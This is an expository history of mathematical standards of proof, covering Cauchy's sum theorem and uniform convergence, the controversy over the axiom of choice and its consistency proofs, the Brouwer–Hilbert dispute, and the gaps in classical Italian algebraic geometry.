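Suppose an infinite sum of functions, u₀(x) + u₁(x) + u₂(x) + …, converges, meaning that the running totals approach a limit s(x). In 1821 Cauchy stated that if every term is continuous near some value of x, then so is s. He split the sum into the first n terms, sₙ(x), and the remainder, rₙ(x). Moving from x to a nearby point x + α changes sₙ only slightly, because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The remainder is tiny at both points if n is large, because the series converges. Cauchy concluded that s changes only slightly and so must be continuous.

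In 1826 Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem seemed to suffer exceptions. His example was

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous. For x between −π and π, the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2, about 1.57, as x rises toward π. But at x = π every sine is zero, so the sum is 0. Just beyond π, the sum is close to −π/2. In a letter that year, Abel used the same series to show that careless reasoning leads to π/2 = 0. Fourier already knew of such series, according to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, but Abel presented this one as a problem for Cauchy.

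The theorem had failed, but its proof still looked sound. *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example that makes the fault easier to see. Take a series whose first n terms add up to (1 − x)ⁿ, for x from 0 to 1. As n grows, the total stays at 1 when x = 0 but shrinks to 0 at any larger x, so the sum of the series jumps at x = 0. The table shows how many terms it takes to bring the total within 0.1 of its limit.

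| x | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |

The series converges at each of these points, but no single n is large enough for all of them. Cauchy's proof needs one n that makes the remainder small both at x and at every point close to it. If we increase n to make the remainder small at a nearby point, sₙ becomes steeper, and we have to move closer to x to keep the change in sₙ small. The closer point may then need an even larger n.

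The notation of the time made this hard to notice. Abel wrote ω for any quantity that could become arbitrarily small. Sørensen shows that Cauchy's argument, written in this notation, takes only a few lines and uses ω for several different quantities, without indicating that one depends on another.

The missing condition is uniform convergence. A series converges in the ordinary sense if, for every x and every ε > 0, there is an N such that |s(x) − sₘ(x)| < ε for all m > N. This N may depend on x. The series converges uniformly if, for every ε > 0, one N works for every x in the interval.

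With this condition, the proof works. Given ε, we can choose n so that the remainder is below ε/3 at every point of the interval. We can then choose δ so that sₙ changes by less than ε/3 when x moves by less than δ. The change in s is at most the change in sₙ plus the two remainders, so it is less than ε. Cauchy's idea was sound, but his theorem needed the condition that one n works for all x.

### Who found the missing condition

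Philipp Seidel and George Stokes each published work on the condition in 1847. Cauchy returned to his theorem in 1853. In a passage quoted in *Cauchy's continuum* (2011), he wrote that it was easy to see how to change the statement so that no exception remained. His new version required that the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one "always" become infinitely small for infinitely large n.

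He tested it on a close relative of Abel's series, sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, whose sum jumps at x = 0. He evaluated the remainder at x = 1/n, a point that moves toward the jump as n grows. There the remainder is the sum of sin(k/n)/k over all k > n. For large n this is close to the area under the curve (sin t)/t from t = 1 onward, which is about 0.62. Since the remainder doesn't shrink at these points, the series fails the new condition and is no longer an exception to the theorem.

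Weierstrass seems to have worked separately. *The development of the concept of uniform convergence in Karl Weierstrass's lectures* (Viertel, 2020) finds uniform convergence in a student's notes from 1861, which require that "the same n is to be taken for all values x". Historians often credit Weierstrass with using the concept earlier, in a paper dated 1841. But he published that paper only in 1894, and it uses a sign for absolute value that does not appear in his students' notes until about 1870. Viertel concludes that somebody revised the paper heavily, so its date is weak evidence of when Weierstrass first used the concept.

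Abel had also asked in 1826 who had proved that one may differentiate an infinite series term by term, and uniform convergence helped here too. Differentiating his own example this way gives cos x − cos 2x + cos 3x − …, which doesn't converge, although the derivative of x/2 is ½. Weierstrass's 1861 lectures gave a condition under which the procedure is valid. If the original series and the series of derivatives both converge uniformly, and their terms are continuous, then the second series is the derivative of the first.

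### Did Cauchy make a mistake?

The usual verdict is that Cauchy's 1821 theorem was wrong. *Where did the examples of Abel's continuity theorem go?* (2020), for instance, calls it erroneous and says that mathematicians could correct it only once they had uniform convergence. But some historians and mathematicians think Cauchy meant something else.

Cauchy wrote constantly about infinitely small quantities. He called a function continuous if an infinitely small change in x always produces an infinitely small change in the function. If he also allowed x to take values infinitely close to an ordinary number, then a series that converges "always" must converge at those values too, and Abel's series does not. The historian Detlef Laugwitz argued in 1987 that Cauchy's supposed errors are correct theorems when read with Cauchy's own concepts. Bascelli, Katz and their colleagues take the word "always"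 and the test at x = 1/n as signs that Cauchy allowed these additional values. They add that his 1853 text contains nothing like the "for every ε there is an N" of the modern definition.

Their opponents say that this reads 20th-century mathematics into a 19th-century text. Cauchy defined an infinitely small quantity as a variable that approaches zero, which sounds like an ordinary limit. Katz replies that in Cauchy's more careful wording such a variable *becomes* infinitely small, which might mean that it turns into a different kind of quantity, but one verb seems too little evidence to settle the matter.

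The case for reading the theorem in terms of infinitesimals is stronger for Cauchy's 1853 statement than for his 1821 one, which lacks the word "always" and which Cauchy himself said needed changing. He may only have been clarifying what he had meant, but a reader in 1821 could not have known that. Whatever he meant, Abel's example showed that readers could take his words in a natural sense and arrive at a false theorem.

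### Infinitesimals lost and recovered

Adopting the new definitions meant giving up infinitely small numbers, or infinitesimals, which Newton, Leibniz and Euler had used to find most of their results. By the end of the 19th century, careful authors were expected to do without them. In 1908 the German mathematician Felix Klein would not rule out a sound theory of infinitesimals, but he thought nobody had made any progress toward one.

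Abraham Robinson did so in the 1960s. One way to build his enlarged number system starts with infinite sequences of real numbers. Two sequences count as the same number if they agree at "almost all" positions, a phrase that a special rule makes precise. An ordinary number such as 5 becomes the sequence 5, 5, 5, …. The sequence 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … is an infinitesimal, because its terms are all positive but fall below any given positive real number after finitely many steps. A theorem called the transfer principle guarantees that a large class of statements true of the real numbers also hold in the new system. For example, sin²x + cos²x = 1 for every x in the new system, including the infinitely small and infinitely large ones.

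In this system, the increase in x² divided by the increase in x is again 2x + o, where o is infinitesimal but not zero. Without setting o to zero, Robinson defines the derivative as the real number infinitely close to 2x + o, which is 2x. Berkeley was right that 2x + o and 2x are different, and Robinson's definition doesn't require them to be equal.

Robinson also proved that a sequence of functions converges uniformly exactly when its members with infinite index are infinitely close to the limit at every point, including the new points. The series in the table fails this condition at x = 1/n for infinite n, where (1 − 1/n)ⁿ is infinitely close to 1/e, about 0.37, while the limit is 0. This test is much like Cauchy's own. Robinson suggested reading Cauchy's 1853 theorem this way, though he thought the 1821 version needed an added assumption. The historian Detlef Spalt objected that a theorem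 that needs an extra assumption has not been vindicated, and *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) accepts this objection only for the 1821 version.

Someone who distrusts infinitesimals can use these methods without accepting new theorems about ordinary numbers. Katz describes SPOT, a theory of infinitesimals that is a conservative extension of the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, so anything it proves about the objects those axioms describe can also be proved from the axioms alone. Mathematicians in the 18th century had no such argument, which meets the stricter standard of proof and shows that the looser-looking steps do no harm. But the argument relies on logic and set theory that did not exist when Weierstrass was lecturing, so his generation had good reason at the time to abandon infinitesimals.

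### The four tests

Old results largely survived the change. The derivative of x² is still 2x, and Euler's cosine series is still correct. Cauchy's theorem survived in a narrower form, for the reason shown in the table above. The worst losses were among divergent series, which Abel called creations of the Devil and wanted to ban. Some of these losses were unnecessary. Katz notes that later mathematicians found summation methods that justify some of the older proofs.

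Users of the old standard could also recognize the errors that the new one exposed. They could see that sin x, sin 2x and sin 3x are all zero at x = π without the definition of uniform convergence. Even Cauchy, who had more to lose than anyone by admitting a problem, agreed in 1853 that his statement needed changing, though this was 27 years after Abel's footnote.

The agreement among checkers is good but not perfect evidence, because they may not have worked independently. Seidel, Stokes, Cauchy and Weierstrass arrived at closely related conditions. Viertel knows of no place where Weierstrass cited the others' work on the theorem, but Weierstrass could still have known about it. The historian Pierre Dugac thought that one of Abel's letters, in print since 1839, had partly inspired Weierstrass.

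The revision of calculus was weakest in its record-keeping. Readers can see that a theorem depends on uniform convergence when the theorem mentions it, but nobody went through the older literature to list the results that had silently assumed it. Weierstrass's definition spread mainly through handwritten lecture notes. In an 1865 textbook, Reinhold Hoppe promised a rigorous foundation for calculus, and he used Weierstrass's phrase "convergence at the same rate" differently, to compare how fast two series converge. Because Cauchy never said exactly which values x could take, historians still disagree about whether his theorem was false.

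## Tracking a disputed principle: the axiom of choice

Mathematicians kept much better records of where they used the axiom of choice than they had for uniform convergence. Several leading analysts rejected the axiom after Ernst Zermelo stated it in 1904. Others kept using it, but some noted which theorems depended on it. Logicians eventually proved limits on the problems it could cause.

*A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) retells a story Bertrand Russell used to explain the axiom. A rich man owns infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. If he wants one shoe from each pair, he can ask his butler for the left ones. But the two socks in a pair are identical, so he can't give the butler a rule for picking one sock from every pair. The axiom of choice is the assumption that a set containing exactly one sock from each pair exists anyway. More generally,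 it is the assumption that for any collection of nonempty sets, there is a function f that assigns to each set A in the collection a member f(A) of A.

Mathematicians don't need the axiom for a finite collection, or when a rule determines the choices. For pairs of real numbers, for example, a function can choose the smaller number in each pair. For pairs of arbitrary *sets* of real numbers, it is far from obvious how to produce a choice function, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice*.

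### Zermelo's proof

Zermelo wanted the axiom in order to prove that every set has a well-ordering, an arrangement in which every nonempty part of the set has a first member. The usual order of the integers is not a well-ordering, because it has no first member, but the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … is. Nobody knew of a well-ordering for the real numbers. In 1883 Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, had called it a law of thought that every set has a well-ordering, and he later tried and failed to prove it. His theory of infinite sizes depended on it, because without it two infinite sets might differ in size with neither being larger.

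Cantor imagined taking members out of a set one after another, and continuing beyond infinity. Zermelo thought this stretched our intuition of time too far. His own proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) sets out, makes all the choices at the start:

1. Let M be any set. By the axiom, there is a function γ that assigns to each nonempty subset of M one of its members.
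2. Call a well-ordered subset of M a γ-set if each member is the one that γ assigns to whatever remains of M after the earlier members are gone. The first member has to be γ(M).
3. Of any two different γ-sets, one is just the beginning of the other, because γ leaves no freedom about what comes next.
4. Combine all the γ-sets. The result, G, is also a γ-set, and it is the largest.
5. G contains everything in M. Otherwise γ would assign a member to the remainder, and putting that member at the end of G would give a larger γ-set.

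For example, if M consists of a, b and c, and γ picks b from the whole set and c from what is left, the order is b, c, a. The proof gives no order for the real numbers that anyone could write down, because nobody can specify γ.

Zermelo's paper was three pages long. Martin-Löf thinks it started the liveliest discussion mathematicians have had about whether to accept an axiom (*100 years of Zermelo’s axiom of choice*, 2006). Most of the published replies were critical.

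### Existence without a definition

The French analyst Émile Borel objected that Zermelo had given no rule for making the choices. Hadamard (1905) defended Zermelo in *Cinq lettres sur la théorie des ensembles*, and René Baire, Henri Lebesgue and Borel answered him in the same collection of letters. Hadamard separated the question of whether the function γ exists from the question of whether anyone can describe it. He thought the second question belonged to psychology, because it concerned the powers of the human mind. He also pointed out that Borel's own work on infinite series relied on correspondences Borel could not describe.

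Lebesgue asked whether one can prove that a mathematical object exists without defining it. He thought not, though he called this a matter of convention and admitted that he had often used the word "exist" more loosely. He argued that making infinitely many choices has to mean giving a law that determines them, because no one lives long enough to write them down one by one. He also asked how Zermelo could be sure he was talking about the same γ throughout his proof when he could not specify it even to himself.

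Baire went further, arguing that being given a set does not mean being given all its subsets, so it is meaningless to speak of choosing an element from each. Borel was more accommodating in practice and was willing to use arguments about uncountable collections as a physicist uses a speculative theory, to suggest results that he would then prove another way. This is one safe way to use a distrusted rule, but it works only where another proof is available.

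Hadamard compared his opponents to the mathematicians who once insisted that every function must have a formula. He expected both sides to hold their positions forever.

### The critics' own proofs

Zermelo replied at length in 1908. Giuseppe Peano had rejected the axiom because it did not follow from his own list of logical principles. Zermelo argued that Peano could only have arrived at this list by examining what mathematicians actually do, and that mathematicians used choice. He also listed seven problems that he thought nobody could handle without the axiom. According to Scientific American, he showed that some of his fiercest critics had relied on it in their own work without realizing it.

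Lebesgue's theory of length, for example, includes the claim that if infinitely many sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … do not overlap, the length of their union is the sum of their lengths. The usual proof covers each set with intervals whose total length is only slightly too large. Each set has many such coverings, and the proof must choose one for each. As Blass and Kulshreshtha explain, nobody can prove the claim from the other standard axioms alone. In his letter, Lebesgue had rejected the standard proof that every infinite set contains an infinite sequence because it makes infinitely many choices without a law. He seems not to have noticed that his own theory relied on such choices too.

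The critics could judge this argument by their own standard. They could either give up some of their theorems or accept at least a limited form of the axiom, and some accepted it for countable collections, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on.

But Zermelo had shown only that mathematicians already used the principle. Their standard of proof had gradually changed, and by stating the principle as an axiom, he let them debate it openly. He had not shown that using it was safe, and mathematicians had a recent reason to worry that it might not be.

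### Russell's paradox and the doubled ball

The logician Gottlob Frege had assumed that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. He too thought that mathematicians already relied on this assumption without stating it. In 1902 Russell wrote to him that the assumption leads to a contradiction. It implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Frege admitted in print that the law behind this assumption had never seemed as obvious to him as his other laws.

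In 1908 Zermelo published a list of axioms for set theory that avoid Russell's paradox. Under these axioms, a property can only be used to separate members from a set that is already given. Given a set M, let M₀ be the set of all members of M that are not members of themselves. Russell's argument no longer produces a contradiction. It shows only that M₀ is not a member of M, and therefore that no set contains everything. Zermelo admitted that he could not prove his axioms consistent and could only point out that the known paradoxes had disappeared.

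With later additions by Abraham Fraenkel and others, these became the usual axioms of mathematics. Logicians write ZF for the list without the axiom of choice and ZFC for the list with it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Math's Final Axiom Proved So Controversial* (2026), Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is now so widely accepted that mathematicians hardly think about it.

In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. The total volume can double, even though moving a piece doesn't change its volume, because some of the pieces can't be assigned any volume, not even zero.

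Giuseppe Vitali had used the axiom in 1905 to construct a set that has no length. Two numbers between 0 and 1 go in the same group if they differ by a fraction, and the axiom lets us pick one number from each group to form a set V. Sliding a copy of V along the line by each fraction between −1 and 1 gives infinitely many copies that do not overlap, cover everything from 0 to 1, and fit between −1 and 2. V cannot have length zero, because all the copies together would then have length zero and could not cover the interval from 0 to 1. It cannot have a positive length either, because the copies would then have infinite total length and could not fit into a space of length 3.

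The alternatives to choice are also strange, though critics could reasonably take these results as evidence against it. Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that, given an assumption about very large infinite sets, ZF is consistent with the claim that every set of real numbers has a length. Blass and Kulshreshtha point out that this claim implies that Vitali's groups outnumber the real numbers they contain. Someone who rejects choice because it offends intuition would have to explain why this consequence is more acceptable.

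### Recording what depends on choice

In 1918 the Polish mathematician Wacław Sierpiński published a survey of the uses of the axiom of choice in set theory and analysis. He thought mathematicians should know which theorems had been proved with it, and exactly where each proof used it, whether or not they accepted it. If the axiom ever led to a contradiction, they would know which results to withdraw.

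Tarski proved that the axiom of choice is equivalent to the statement that every infinite set A has as many members as there are ordered pairs of members of A. Eric Schechter repeats a story that Maurice Fréchet and Lebesgue both rejected the paper when Tarski submitted it in Paris. Fréchet objected that an implication between two well-known truths was not a new result, and Lebesgue that an implication between two falsehoods was of no interest. Both missed that the result is valuable because it holds whether or not one accepts the axiom.

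By the end of the 1930s, the axiom had become a standard part of mathematical training. Martin-Löf says this happened mainly because topology, algebra and other fields needed it. Usefulness is a weak reason to believe an axiom, since an axiom that led to a contradiction could be used to prove anything. For more than 30 years, mathematicians used choice without a proof that it would not introduce a contradiction.

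### How much harm could the axiom do?

A relative consistency proof shows that if one system is free of contradiction, then so is another. For example, we can read "point" in Euclid's geometry as a pair of real numbers and "line" as an equation. The axioms of geometry then become true statements about numbers, so anyone who derived a contradiction from them could translate it into a contradiction about numbers.

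Kurt Gödel did something similar for choice in 1938. Within any universe of sets that satisfies ZF, he constructed a smaller one called L. He built it in stages, adding at each stage only the sets that a formula could define from sets already present. We can order the sets in L by the stage at which they first appear, then alphabetically by the formulas that define them, and then by the order of the earlier sets that those formulas mention. The rule for choosing from any set in L is then to take the member that comes first.

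Gödel also proved that the axioms of ZF hold in L. If someone derived a contradiction from ZFC, they could replace "set" with "set in L" throughout the derivation. Every axiom used, including choice, would become a theorem of ZF, so the result would be a contradiction in ZF alone. Choice therefore adds no new risk of contradiction. The proof does not show that ZF itself is consistent, which ZF cannot prove unless it is inconsistent.

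L can also be used to show that adding choice to ZF yields no new theorems of ordinary arithmetic. The natural numbers, their sums and their products are the same in L as outside it, so a statement that mentions only natural numbers is true in L exactly when it is true outside. One such statement is Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Any proof of it from ZFC can be read as a proof about L, which shows that ZF proves the theorem holds in L. Since the numbers are the same, ZF also proves the theorem itself.

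ZFC is a conservative extension of ZF for arithmetic, though not for statements about arbitrary sets of points, such as the Banach–Tarski theorem. This is a stronger assurance than consistency, because a consistent system can still prove false statements about numbers. A mathematician who rejects the axiom of choice can believe every arithmetic theorem her colleagues prove with it, as long as she trusts ZF.

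Gödel's result left open whether choice follows from ZF. Fraenkel had made progress on this question in 1922 with an idea much like Russell's socks. He started with infinitely many featureless objects, arranged in pairs, and kept only the sets that depend on finitely many of these objects, in the sense that swapping the two members of any other pair leaves the set unchanged. Suppose one of the remaining sets is a function that picks an object from each pair. Since it depends on finitely many objects, some pair, c and d, contains none of them. Swapping c and d must then leave the function unchanged. But if it picked c before the swap, it picks d afterwards. So no such function remains, although the other axioms still hold.

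This worked only for featureless objects, which ZF does not have. Paul Cohen solved the problem in 1963 with a method called forcing. A later version of the method enlarges the universe with generalized sets, for which a statement such as "x is a member of y" can have truth values besides true and false. Symmetries among these truth values can swap some of the new sets, as Fraenkel swapped his objects. Cohen used this kind of swapping to build a universe where the axioms of ZF hold but a countable collection of pairs of sets of real numbers has no choice function. So if ZF is consistent, nobody can prove or refute the axiom of choice from it.

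Sierpiński could show that a particular proof used choice, but Cohen's method let logicians show that every proof of a theorem must use some form of it, by finding a universe where ZF holds and the theorem fails. The table gives some examples and draws on Blass and Kulshreshtha and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| Theorem | How much choice it needs |
|---|---|
| Every set has a well-ordering | All of it |
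| Every vector space has a basis | All of it |
| Some set of real numbers has no length | Some, but less than the full axiom |
| The lengths of countably many separate sets add up | Some, and countable choice is enough |
| Every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence | None |
| However we color the natural numbers with finitely many colors, some infinite set of them has all its finite sums of distinct members in one color | None |

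The last entry is Hindman's theorem. Neil Hindman's original proof avoids the axiom of choice but is very hard to follow, while a shorter and prettier proof uses the axiom twice. Because the original proof exists, mathematicians can read the prettier one and still know that the theorem does not depend on choice. Lean can now list the axioms used in any theorem's proof.

### Hilbert and Brouwer

The next dispute was over the law of excluded middle, the logical principle that every statement is either true or false. The law allows proofs like this one that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a to the power b is rational. Let c be √2 to the power √2. If c is rational, take a = b = √2. If c is irrational, take a = c and b = √2, since c to the power √2 is (√2)² = 2. One of these pairs must work, but the proof doesn't show which.

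Brouwer would not accept this as a proof that such numbers exist. He held that mathematics consists of mental constructions, so asserting "A or B" requires a construction that proves A or one that proves B. On this view, the law of excluded middle implies that mathematicians can settle every question, which nobody is entitled to assume about infinite collections. A consistency proof did not impress him, because he thought a theory could be incorrect without ever producing a contradiction, just as an act can be a crime even if no court can punish it.

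David Hilbert thought that a mathematical object exists if the axioms describing it are consistent. He said that taking away the law of excluded middle would be like forbidding boxers to use their fists. He hoped to win the argument using only reasoning that Brouwer had to accept. He planned to treat proofs as finite strings of symbols and show, by elementary reasoning about those strings, that the usual rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorems upset this plan in 1931.

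The quarrel over logic turned out to overlap with the quarrel over choice. In 1975 Radu Diaconescu showed that, in a version of set theory without excluded middle, the axiom of choice implies it. A later form of the argument is short:

1. Take any statement A. Let U contain 0, and also 1 if A is true. Let V contain 1, and also 0 if A is true.
2. Use choice to pick u from U and v from V. By the definitions of the two sets, either A is true, or u = 0 and v = 1.
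3. In the second case, u and v differ. But if A were true, U and V would be the same set, and a function has to pick the same member from the same set. So A is false.
4. Hence A is either true or false.

Some constructive mathematicians nevertheless accept a form of choice. If a proof that every set in a collection has a member must supply a method for finding one, that method already selects a member from each set. Martin-Löf traces the difficulty to the requirement in step 3 that the function give the same answer for the same set, however we describe it. This objection is much narrower than Borel's, and nobody in 1905 had the tools to state it.

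### A translation and an editorial board

In 1933 Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen independently found a way to translate arithmetic with excluded middle, known as classical arithmetic, into the arithmetic that Brouwer's followers accepted. The translation changes two kinds of expression and leaves the rest alone:

| Classical statement | Translation |
|---|---|
| A or B | A and B are not both false |
| There is an x such that A(x) | It is not the case that A(x) is false for every x |

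The translation turns "A or not A" into the claim that A and not-A are not both false. Brouwer could accept this, because if both were false we would have a contradiction. The method also works for whole proofs. Anyone can settle an equation between particular numbers by calculating, so Brouwer's followers accepted that such an equation holds if it is not false. The expressions that remain after translation, such as "and", "not" and "for every x", preserve this property. Every translated statement therefore holds if it is not false, and the classical steps that rely on excluded middle remain valid.

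The equation 0 = 1 translates into itself, so a contradiction in classical arithmetic would give one in Brouwer's arithmetic too. Excluded middle therefore could not introduce a contradiction into arithmetic, and both sides accepted the reasoning that showed this. A theorem with no "or" or "there is" in it also translates into itself. For example, if the claim that a² never equals 2b² for positive whole numbers a and b has a classical proof, it also has one that Brouwer would accept. The two sides still disagreed about what "there is" means, and the translation does not carry over so easily to set theory with choice.

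By then the public quarrel had ended for other reasons. A review of Jeremy Gray's history *Plato's ghost* (2013) recounts how Hermann Weyl, once Brouwer's most prominent supporter, lost his enthusiasm, and how Hilbert grew more and more scornful of opposition. Although Brouwer and Hilbert never reconciled, their conflict ended in 1928, after a politically charged congress in Bologna, with Brouwer's removal from the editorial board of *Mathematische Annalen*, the journal that had published Zermelo's proof.

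Brouwer's removal as an editor of the journal gave nobody a reason to believe in the law of excluded middle. Most mathematicians already used the law, so his defeat didn't change their standard of proof. Their best argument that the law was harmless in arithmetic came five years later.

### Was there a revolution?

The mathematician Frank Quinn argues in *A Revolution in Mathematics* that these disputes were part of a revolution in mathematical method, between about 1890 and 1930, that was as deep as those in the sciences. Earlier mathematicians had resolved doubts partly as scientists do, by comparing a result with accepted conclusions, physical reality or the opinion of authorities. Their successors accepted a result only if its proof broke no rules, which required self-contained definitions and proofs that didn't appeal to physical intuition or to precedents such as Euler's. Quinn thinks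 the new methods let ordinary mathematicians do reliable work that had mostly been limited to an elite.

Quinn names Henri Poincaré as the most visible opponent. Poincaré thought that constructing the real numbers from the integers damaged people's intuitive understanding of continuity. Venkatesh notes in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that Poincaré appreciated Hilbert's axioms for geometry but complained that Hilbert ignored the psychological origin of the first proposition. Quinn adds that most philosophers remained unconvinced, and that Felix Klein helped keep 19th-century methods in schools, where Quinn thinks they still prevail.

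The best evidence for Quinn's thesis is that mathematicians reclassified some old theorems as unproved, which is a change in what counts as a proof. His dates are harder to defend, because Cauchy and Weierstrass had demanded precise definitions decades earlier, and Gray describes a gradual transformation beginning around 1820. Quinn also says that young mathematicians "voted with their feet", but that shows only that they found the new methods attractive.

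Traditionalists had better reasons than popularity to take the change seriously. In 1872 Weierstrass presented a continuous curve that has no tangent at any point, and in 1890 Peano described one that passes through every point of a square. Anyone who trusted their intuition about curves could follow these examples and see that it had misled them. Poincaré complained in 1908 that people now invented functions only to expose the defects in their fathers' reasoning, but he did not deny that the defects existed.

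## Standards that slipped: Italian algebraic geometry

The Italian algebraic geometers of the early 20th century let their standard of proof slip without noticing, whereas the mathematicians who argued about uniform convergence and the axiom of choice knew that their standard was in dispute. The Italians built a major theory of modern mathematics, but they came to accept proofs that outsiders could not confirm, and eventually some false theorems.

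Algebraic geometers study the shapes that polynomial equations define. The equation x² + y² = 1 gives a curve, the circle, and x² + y² + z² = 1 gives a surface, the sphere. The Italians usually let the variables be complex numbers, which gives a surface four real dimensions, so nobody can picture it directly. The German geometer Max Noether used to say that God created the curves and the Devil the surfaces. Even so, Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques sorted the surfaces into a few broad classes within a few decades.

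The Italian geometers relied on a trained geometric intuition. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) describes how the school thought of exploring surfaces as a kind of seeing. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) quotes a 1928 speech in which Castelnuovo defended this view. He said that giving up intuition would put out the one faint flame that could guide geometers through a dark forest.

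### One theorem and its proofs

The school's longest dispute was about how curves can move on a surface. A family of curves is linear, roughly, if varying t in an equation such as f + tg = 0 gives every curve in the family. On certain surfaces, called irregular, a curve can also move in ways that no linear family includes. Each surface has a whole number q, its irregularity, which geometers can calculate without moving any curves. The Fundamental Theorem of Algebraic Surfaces says that the number of independent extra ways to move equals q.

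Enriques wanted to deduce this from another theorem, the completeness of the characteristic system. Suppose we move a curve C slightly. The new curve crosses C at certain points, and as the movement gets smaller, these points approach a limiting set on C. For example, the line y = t(x − 1) crosses the line y = 0 at x = 1 however small t is, so the limiting set is that point. The theory of curves determines which sets of points could arise this way. The completeness theorem says that, for a suitable C, all of them do.

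In 1904 Enriques took each candidate set and constructed a curve "infinitely close" to C that crosses C there. In modern terms, this curve meets all the requirements if we neglect the square of the tiny displacement. The geometer David Mumford confirms that this part is correct (*Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, 2011). But Enriques also assumed that each infinitely close curve was the start of a real movement of C, which is not always true. For example, the line y = 0 and the parabola y = x² meet only at the origin. If a point moves a tiny distance t along the line from there, it misses the parabola by t². If we neglect t², the point seems to stay on both curves as it moves, but it can't move at all without leaving at least one of them.

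Francesco Severi, the third leader of the school, published his own proof in 1905. The table gives the theorem's history from then on, based on the accounts of De Toffoli and Fontanari and of Mumford.

| Year | Author | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | Enriques | Gap: infinitely close curves may not extend to real ones |
| 1905 | Severi | Relies on the same unproved assumption |
| 1910 | Henri Poincaré | Correct, but uses analysis instead of algebraic geometry |
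| 1936 | Enriques | Right idea, with undefined terms and gaps |
| 1938 | Beniamino Segre | Beyond repair |
| 1942 | Enriques | Right idea, not rigorous |
| 1942 | Severi | Contains a radical error |
| 1958 | Severi | Depends on a principle he thought it natural to suppose true |
| 1960s | Mumford, using Alexander Grothendieck's methods | Correct and purely algebraic |

Geometers accepted the first two proofs for about 15 years, until Severi himself pointed out the assumption in 1921. By then Poincaré had proved the theorem using analysis, but Enriques and Severi kept looking for another proof because they thought an algebraic theorem should not need analysis.

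In 1936 Enriques tried to close the gap by adding infinitely close curves, so that repeated small moves would add up to a larger one. He had no definition to justify this, but Mumford found one. Let t₁ and t₂ be tiny quantities whose squares are zero, and let s = t₁ + t₂. Then s² = 2t₁t₂, which need not be zero, although s³ is. The sum therefore extends the movement by one more order. To use it, we have to write t₁t₂ as s²/2, and longer sums require dividing by 6, 24 and so on.

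Mathematicians also work with number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0, and the completeness theorem can fail in them. A correct proof must therefore use a property of the complex numbers that these systems lack, and Enriques did not know that he was using one. Mumford still credits him with a nearly complete proof, about as rigorous as Leibniz's calculus. Enriques called it fully rigorous, but Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book after his death in 1946, warned readers that the argument had many gaps.

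### What hid the problem

Poincaré's proof made the later mistakes harder to notice. The theorem was true, so nobody could refute a bad proof of it with a counterexample. Enriques was also usually right about which results were true, so colleagues who trusted his intuition seldom had reason to regret it.

Severi's intuition was less reliable. In 1946 he published a supposed proof that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Wolf Barth later constructed one with 65. According to De Toffoli and Fontanari, Severi had been careful before the First World War but grew so confident afterwards that he presented conjectures as theorems. He was also hard to challenge. The fascist racial laws of 1938 forced Enriques and Segre, who were Jewish, out of their university posts. In 1939 Severi founded Italy's national institute for advanced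 mathematics, and he became its president for life. When the rivals Severi and Enriques published their proofs in the same Swiss journal in 1942, Severi was able to add a note to his paper, but Enriques, by his own account, was not.

*From internationalization to autarky*, a study of mathematics in Rome between the wars, describes a turn from the international outlook of Castelnuovo and Enriques to an isolation that Severi personified. This isolation would have reduced the school's contact with critics who did not share its habits. But it can't fully explain the slip in standards, because geometers had accepted the proofs of 1904 and 1905 while the school was still outward-looking.

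Experts could also know about an error without telling anyone. In a letter that Mumford (1994) forwarded under the title *False theorems in print?*, Barry Mazur describes a paper by Ugo Morin with a false proof about a class of four-dimensional shapes. Gino Fano, another Italian geometer, later cited the paper often, but only its correct parts. He may have known about the error or had no use for that result. Either way, a student who read both papers would have found no warning about the error.

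Enriques and Severi both accepted correctness in each step as a norm, and both distinguished it from a faithful description of mathematical facts. De Toffoli and Fontanari therefore attribute the school's problem to a gap between rigor and what a community accepts as rigorous in practice. They date this gap to the 1930s, but the acceptance of the first two proofs suggests that it existed earlier. The decline fits the definition of drift, since the school's official standard stayed the same while its members accepted weaker and weaker arguments as proofs.

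### How Zariski and Weil rebuilt the field

Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, explained in his 1935 survey of algebraic surfaces which proofs of the Fundamental Theorem failed. He then set out to put the Italian results on a sound basis using the algebra of polynomials. André Weil wanted to apply geometry to number theory, where he had to work in number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Intuition about complex surfaces was a poor guide there, so he needed definitions that did not depend on it. He published *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry* in 1946.

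The line y = 0 and the parabola y = x² meet at one point, but geometers count it twice, because moving the line up slightly produces two crossing points. The Italians often counted by moving figures in this way, without proving that every movement gives the same answer. For two plane curves, an algebraic definition gives the count directly, and a reader can check it without visualizing anything. If y = 0 and y = x², then x² = 0, so every polynomial in x and y reduces to the form a + bx. This form has two free coefficients, so the point counts twice.

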